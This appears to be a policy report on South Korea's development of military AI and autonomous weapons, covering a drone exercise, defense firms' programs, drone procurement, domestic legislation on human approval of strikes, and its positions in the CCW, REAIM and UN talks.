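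Officers could easily approve the recommendations in this exercise because the army had set up the enemy positions itself and there were no civilians to mistake for soldiers. There is no sign that the exercise deliberately included wrong recommendations, which would have shown how often officers caught them.

The suicide drones are harder to judge because the order came before they took off, and Bahk does not say whether a soldier guided each one until it hit. If so, a person could still have called off the attack. If the drones picked their own aim points, the commander approved an attack on a group and let software choose the individual targets. The exercise also included a drone with a rifle, which could both find and attack a target. To defend against incoming drones, the exercise used a jammer, an armored vehicle's gun and a laser. Bahk does not say who authorized the defensive shots.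 Automatic fire would be easier to justify against drones than against people, as long as the system could reliably recognize the army's own aircraft.

Most units today do not work the way units did in the exercise. The army has been testing squads of soldiers and machines since July 2026 and plans trials with a company in 2027 and a battalion in 2028. It also wants to move from one operator per drone to one person supervising several, which creates the same problem as having one soldier approve shots for ten guns.

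A group led by Samsung SDS is developing a military smartphone that can control drones from different manufacturers (Kim, 2026, *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation*). The army wants a phone-like device that also handles target processing, and aims to equip all its units for AI-based operations by 2034 (이, 2026, *육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 지능형 전환… DMZ 지뢰 작전 공방에 갇힌 계룡대*). A soldier using a phone to approve an attack would see much less than the battalion commander's staff saw at Yangpyeong.

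### What the arms makers are developing

The main programs differ in how close the AI comes to choosing a target. The descriptions below follow Choi.

| Firm | Program | What the AI does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanwha | Loitering Precision Guided Weapon | Detects targets in flight and launches suicide drones against them | In development; target 2029 |
| Hanwha | K9A3 self-propelled howitzer | Drives the vehicle and helps it operate with crewed ones | In development |
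| LIG | Unmanned surface vessels | Navigate by themselves; the boats can also scout and attack | In development |
| KAI (Korea Aerospace Industries) | K-AILOT, an AI pilot | Detects targets, analyzes the situation and proposes responses | In development; AI-piloted teaming after 2030 |

Choi reports no statement from Hanwha, LIG or KAI that a person must approve each strike by these weapons. The firms may have said so elsewhere, or the military may require such approval by contract, but a buyer or member of parliament cannot tell from the product descriptions.

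The question is most pressing for Hanwha's loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it hits a target. A soldier has to launch it, but if it then finds and attacks a target without further approval, that soldier has approved a search of an area, not an attack on a specific target. By the usual definition, this would make it an autonomous weapon. Alternatively, it could send back a picture and wait for a soldier's decision. That requires a radio link, which North Korea would try to jam, so designers have to decide what the weapon does when the link fails. It can break off the attack, which wastes an expensive weapon, or continue alone. This choice may matter more than any general promise about human control, because jamming is most likely in the kind of war the weapon is built for.

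The K9A3 raises less difficulty because its AI is for driving, and the howitzer can still require a crew to order every shot. LIG's boats combine self-navigation with weapons, but Choi does not say that the same software controls both.

K-AILOT falls in between. The word "proposing" suggests that a human pilot or controller picks the response, but Choi also describes autonomous mission execution. Both could be true, for different missions. KAI wants to use the system with the KF-21 fighter and the drones that would fly beside it, and to bring AI to older aircraft such as the FA-50 and the Surion helicopter. A pilot flying a fighter in combat would have little attention left to check proposed targets from several drones.

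### Drones and "drone warriors"

Drones are likely to reach ordinary units sooner than these larger weapons. In June 2026 the defense ministry announced a plan for 500,000 "drone warriors", which many people took to mean 500,000 drones. Choi's paper, published three months earlier, also describes the military as developing 500,000 war drones. *Korea launches joint drone headquarters* (Bahk, 2026) reports that a ministry official told reporters the number refers to the size of the armed forces, and that every service member should learn to use a drone as they now learn to use a rifle. The armed forces have fewer than 500,000 members.

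The ministry plans to buy enough training drones to have about 11,000 in 2026 and about 60,000 by 2029, roughly one per squad. It also wants more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones, including short-range scouts and loitering munitions. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *South Korea planning to expand its drone capabilities against North Korea*, gives a total of 110,000 drones by 2029, which may or may not include both groups. Ahn, then defense minister, said the drones would use only South Korean parts. The ministry also plans to introduce AI-based swarms and to speed up K-LUCAS, a planned long-range attack drone, by simplifying its requirements. It has not said publicly what K-LUCAS may do without approval.

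A soldier who flies one small training drone by hand, watching its camera feed, has as much control over it as over a rifle and perhaps a better view of the target. A soldier does not have that control over a swarm, because nobody can steer twenty drones at once.

The ministry has also changed who may order drone strikes. Under the old arrangement, the services mostly used drones for reconnaissance while a separate Drone Operations Command carried out strikes. That command became a political liability after Yoon's government sent military drones into North Korea. Prosecutors said the aim was to justify his attempt to impose martial law in 2024, and in June 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to 30 years in prison over the incursion. A requirement for human approval would not have prevented those flights, because the failure was in controlling the people who ordered them.

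The Defense Drone Agency replaced the drone command at the start of November 2026 and held its launch ceremony on November 2. It has 100 staff, down from about 280 under the command, and no combat units. It reviews what drones the services need, standardizes equipment, and helps with testing, while DAPA still signs the contracts. Each service now carries out its own drone strikes, and the Joint Chiefs coordinate them. An official quoted in *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement* (Bahk, 2026) said the change was made because drone strikes work better when planned together with artillery and aircraft.

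This makes military sense. Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defense and Security Forum, a critic of the ministry, told Bahk that drones belong at different levels of the military, but he doubts that the military understands modern drone warfare or can buy drones quickly enough. The change also means that many more commanders will order drone strikes, so any rule about human approval will have to work in an ordinary battalion and not just in one specialized headquarters.

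### Could these systems make war more likely?

Choi, a research fellow at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, expects AI to improve surveillance, target recognition and missile interception. She argues it could still make a conflict more likely in three ways. Imperfect AI could mislead commanders into an unintended escalation. Faster decisions could start the fighting sooner and leave less time to talk to the other side. Forces that depend on networks could overreact if an enemy hit an important hub, because a limited attack might look like the start of a larger one.

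Her first concern depends on what the software is used for and how accurate it is, and South Korea has published almost no accuracy figures. If a border camera mistakes a deer for a person, a patrol makes an unnecessary trip, but if the software behind South Korea's missile defenses wrongly reports a North Korean launch, leaders may have minutes to decide whether to believe it. An error rate that is acceptable at the border could be intolerable in missile defense, so success at the border is weak evidence for trusting similar tools in a nuclear crisis.

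The danger raised in the second concern is real, but it comes more from military plans than from the software. Software that spots preparations for an attack ten minutes earlier gives leaders ten more minutes to check the report and call Pyongyang or Washington, or lets them strike ten minutes sooner. Which they do depends on those plans, and the stated goal of the Kill Chain, South Korea's plan for striking North Korean missiles, is to shorten the time needed to decide. Better warning could therefore easily lead to faster strikes instead of more careful ones.

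KCCS would gradually merge separate systems. This would help commanders share information, but it could also create the kind of hub Choi worries about. The risk depends largely on whether other sites could take over if one failed.

Choi hopes that accurate monitoring of the DMZ could reduce false alerts and help each side check that the other is keeping agreements. Reducing false alerts is realistic, but mutual checking would require North Korea to trust data from South Korean cameras, which seems unlikely unless it could verify the data itself.

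Choi's most worrying argument is that South Korea's military AI could make North Korea more likely to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, even if the AI works as intended. If North Korean leaders believed that South Korea could find and destroy their missiles, they might use them rather than risk losing them. This incentive grows as the South's systems seem more accurate. The Kill Chain would threaten those missiles even without AI, and Choi gives no evidence of how much AI adds to the fear, so the size of the effect is uncertain. She recommends safeguards agreed with the United States and, as far as possible, crisis communications with Pyongyang. Human approval of every South Korean strike would not remove this danger, because North Korea would decide whether to use nuclear weapons first.

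## Rules on military AI at home and at the United Nations

South Korea's general law on AI excludes the military, so it does not require human approval of attacks. The lawmakers who want a separate defense law have said little about human approval. Internationally, South Korea supports human control in principle and wants states to agree on any rules by consensus.

### The AI Basic Act and the defense AI bill

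The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the science minister to draw up a national AI plan every three years and gives a legal basis to a national AI committee and a safety research institute, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. Article 4(2) excludes AI for defense or national security and leaves the details to a presidential decree, so the government can change the scope of the exclusion without going back to parliament. A lawmaker questioned the exclusion in committee in December 2024. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that the science ministry responded to disagreements over the act by saying further legislation could follow.

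For defense, that legislation is the proposed Act on National Defense Artificial Intelligence, which 33 lawmakers from the two main parties submitted on January 27, 2026. They argued that no current law systematically regulates how the military develops, operates and checks AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). The bill would cover AI systems from early research through deployment and maintenance. It would require a basic plan for military AI every three years and create a policy center, a research institute and a committee to decide the main policies. The ministry already has a Defense Data and AI Committee, set up in 2024, but a body created by law would be much harder for a minister to abolish.

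The bill's safety duties are less clear. Boo Seung-chan of the ruling Democratic Party, one of the two lead sponsors, called it "a foundational framework rather than focusing on regulation". Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2026) also quotes Boo as saying that it sets out principles and accountability "at the minimum". Neither account of the bill mentions a duty to have a person approve each attack. Accountability alone would not create one, because the military can hold a commander responsible for a wrongful strike even if nobody approved the target beforehand.

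In October 2026 the defense ministry told parliament that it wanted the bill enacted by the end of the year, to make military AI safe and reliable. There was no sign by early December that it had passed. The bill has support from both parties, which improves its chances, but its final requirements are still unsettled.

The same report to parliament also included a proposal that is not about AI. According to 이's account of the report, the ministry plans to amend the law on military service to give soldiers a legal basis for refusing unlawful orders, because of the 2024 attempt to impose martial law. A soldier who has to approve each shot could use this right to stop an unlawful attack. If a weapon fires by itself, only the people who deploy it or switch it on have that chance.

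### Safety and reliability standards

Any legal duty to make AI weapons reliable will need a test that a weapon can fail. South Korea has no known official standard of this kind, although the Action Plan gives the ministry until the end of 2027 to find a way of evaluating its systems. *A Phased Framework Proposal for the Long-Term Institutionalization of Artificial Intelligence Weapon Systems*, a paper by Korea University researchers, proposes that the state certify in advance that AI weapons are technically stable. It also proposes structures that make clear who is accountable. The ministry is under no obligation to adopt the proposal.

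Certification could cover human control as well as accuracy. For example, testers could cut the radio link to a loitering munition 1,000 times and count how often it attacked without approval. If it never did, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 0.3 percent under those conditions. That may be too high for a weapon the army plans to buy in the thousands, and an enemy would try kinds of jamming the testers hadn't thought of. A physical switch that breaks the firing circuit, of the kind Samsung may have described for the SGR-A1, would be much easier to certify. But a commander might not want the switch, because it would stop the munition from attacking whenever the link failed.

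### South Korea's position on autonomous weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led them since 2017. The group works by consensus, so one state can block a text.

South Korea was fairly cautious early on. In 2015 it said it was "wary" of weapons without meaningful human control, and it also asked that the talks not hold back civilian research on robots. States have never agreed on what makes human control "meaningful". Someone who simply approves every target the software suggests has some control, but perhaps not the kind South Korea meant.

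In 2023 South Korea joined the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, Canada and Poland in submitting draft articles to the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons. The draft would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with existing humanitarian law, such as ones designed to attack civilians. States could use other autonomous weapons if they took measures to keep attacks lawful, but the draft would not require a person to approve each attack.

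This test differs from the one South Korea suggested in 2015. A sentry gun that fires by itself in an area where only soldiers go might well satisfy the draft articles if its commander could predict what it would do. It would still lack meaningful human control if nobody could judge an individual target before it fired. South Korea hasn't explained publicly how it reconciles the two positions, and it may regard lawful use under a responsible commander as enough control.

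South Korea's more recent papers are mainly about where the talks should take place. The Republic of Korea's working paper of November 2024 praised the chair's "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised as the talks went on, and supported continuing to work from it. It called the GGE "the most appropriate forum" for developing rules and practices on autonomous weapons. The Republic of Korea's working paper of November 2025 repeated this and added that, with a year left in the group's mandate, states should focus on fulfilling it "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion".

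South Korea did not name the states it had in mind. The warning fits the countries that wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty better than those content to keep talking, since the latter were in no hurry. The 2025 paper also shows that the preferred forum was working poorly. South Korea expressed "deep regret" that recent annual meetings of the existing treaty's members had not fully achieved their purpose and that the latest had shrunk to a single day.

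The alternative forum is the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution over the objections of a few states. Such resolutions aren't binding, but they can start a process that leads to a treaty. The Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the 2024 one provided for informal consultations in New York the next year. South Korea looked forward to the consultations as a contribution to the GGE's work. For its detailed views on them, it referred readers to a joint explanation of vote and, in 2025, to a joint explanation of position. Neither working paper records how South Korea voted. The papers suggest it accepts discussion in New York as long as Geneva keeps the main role.

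### The 2026 Review Conference

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2026, and the CCW's members had to decide at a Review Conference in Geneva what would follow. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) gave the conference dates as November 16 to 20. The conference overran, and the talks on a treaty mandate collapsed shortly before 5 a.m. on November 21 after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Guardian.

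More than 100 states had pushed for a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Instead, they got a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Ziegler (2026) also reports, in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, that the 128 member states could not agree to negotiate a binding ban. Talks will continue until 2028.

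Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Both accounts could be right if both countries objected but Russia held out longest.

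The result is close to what South Korea had asked for a year earlier. The talks stay in the CCW, decisions still require consensus, and no state has committed to a binding treaty. This doesn't show that South Korea worked for the weaker mandate, because every member had to accept it, including the states that had wanted much more.

Even if the new talks succeed on schedule, engineers will have made many of the design choices by then for South Korean weapons such as Hanwha's loitering munition, due in 2029. States would still have to ratify any treaty.

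### The separate initiative on military AI

South Korea has been much more active on military AI in general, including surveillance, logistics and software that advises commanders. Military AI now has its own meetings and resolutions.

| Forum | Subject | How it reaches decisions | South Korea's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGE under the CCW | Autonomous weapons | Consensus | Participant; co-sponsor of the 2023 draft articles |
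| General Assembly, autonomous weapons resolutions | Autonomous weapons | Majority vote; not binding | Wants the work to support the GGE |
| General Assembly, military AI resolutions | Military AI in general | Majority vote; not binding | Sponsor with the Netherlands |
| REAIM summits | Military AI in general | Countries choose whether to endorse a text | Host of the 2024 summit |

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, a set of nonbinding principles. China attended but did not endorse it.

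South Korea and the Netherlands then took the subject to the General Assembly. Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, asked states for their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General summarized the replies in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (United Nations, 2025). In November 2025 South Korea's deputy UN ambassador, Sangjin Kim, introduced a follow-up resolution with more than 60 co-sponsors in *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5* (2025). The resolution provided for informal exchanges among states in 2026, which Kim described as part of a "step-by-step process". South Korea had also convened a high-level Security Council debate on AI that September, and about 80 states and observers took part.

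South Korea's submission under Resolution 79/239 is its fullest public account of what responsible military AI requires. In it, South Korea says that people remain responsible for what AI does and can never transfer that responsibility to a machine. It also says that those who work with a system should be able to understand, explain and trace its output, a standard the 22nd Division's officers apparently could not have met in 2021. South Korea warns that automation bias, in which people trust a system's answer too readily, could make miscalculation more likely.

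The submission calls for "appropriate human involvement" in the use of force, including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgment and control". A military could meet this standard by requiring a person to approve every shot, but it could also argue that an officer who sets the search area and the permitted types of target is involved enough. South Korea was much firmer on nuclear weapons, calling for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about their use. It has no nuclear weapons, so this stricter rule would constrain other countries. The looser standard on force would apply to its own drones and guns, though the nuclear wording shows that a firmer one is possible.

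The submission also describes binding rules as "premature" until states share an understanding of what responsible military AI is. That remark concerns military AI other than autonomous weapons, so it does not show that South Korea rejects every treaty on those weapons. The argument for waiting is still weak, because South Korea does not explain how anyone would know when states had reached that understanding, and negotiating a text is one of the ways states find out what they agree on.

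There are practical reasons to treat autonomous weapons separately from other military AI. One rule is unlikely to suit both software that orders spare parts and a drone that attacks soldiers, and states that are deadlocked over weapons may still cooperate on testing or training. But some systems fall between the two categories. A program that picks targets and recommends a mortar is a decision aid as long as a commander approves each strike, so the talks on autonomous weapons may not cover it, yet it can influence an attack as much as the software in a drone does. In their *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* (2025), Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand ask instead for a new international instrument covering both military AI and autonomy in weapons.

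### Is consensus worth waiting for?

The best reason to insist on consensus is that a treaty without the main military powers might do little about the weapons most likely to be used. The countries that joined would give up some capabilities while the countries they feared kept theirs. A modest agreement that Russia, China and the United States all followed could prevent more harm than a strict one they ignored. South Korea has more reason than most countries to worry about giving up weapons that an adversary keeps, because North Korea's army is across the border.

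But North Korea isn't a member of the CCW, so even a consensus in Geneva would not bind the country South Korea is arming against. Reciprocity is therefore a weaker reason for Seoul to prefer this forum than it first seems. It is mainly a reason to be careful about joining any treaty that North Korea stays out of, however states negotiate it.

Campaigners object that consensus lets a few states stop the rest from making a treaty. The November result supports them, as does the CCW's longer record. According to The Guardian, the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, though a 2003 protocol deals with clearing explosives left behind after a war. South Korea is in an awkward position because both of its working papers condemn Russia's "illegal war of aggression against Ukraine" and urge Russia to obey the convention, but also defend the forum in which Russia has a veto.

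States have got around such vetoes before. In 2013 North Korea, Iran and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms exports. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days, and South Korea later joined. The convention against cluster munitions also came from outside the CCW, but South Korea has stayed out of it, as have the United States and Russia. South Korea may have joined the Arms Trade Treaty because it barely affected the country's own defenses, and rejected the cluster munitions convention because it would have banned weapons South Korea wanted in case of war with the North. The defense ministry would probably see a treaty on autonomous weapons as more like the cluster munitions convention, especially if it banned automatic fire at people.

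South Korea could still adopt its own rule. Parliament could write into the defense AI bill that a person must approve every attack on people, with an exception for automatic defenses against incoming missiles and drones. This would change little for weapons that already wait for a soldier's approval. It would most affect loitering munitions that lose their radio link and swarms too large for one operator to follow, where the ministry would also have the strongest military reasons to resist the rule.
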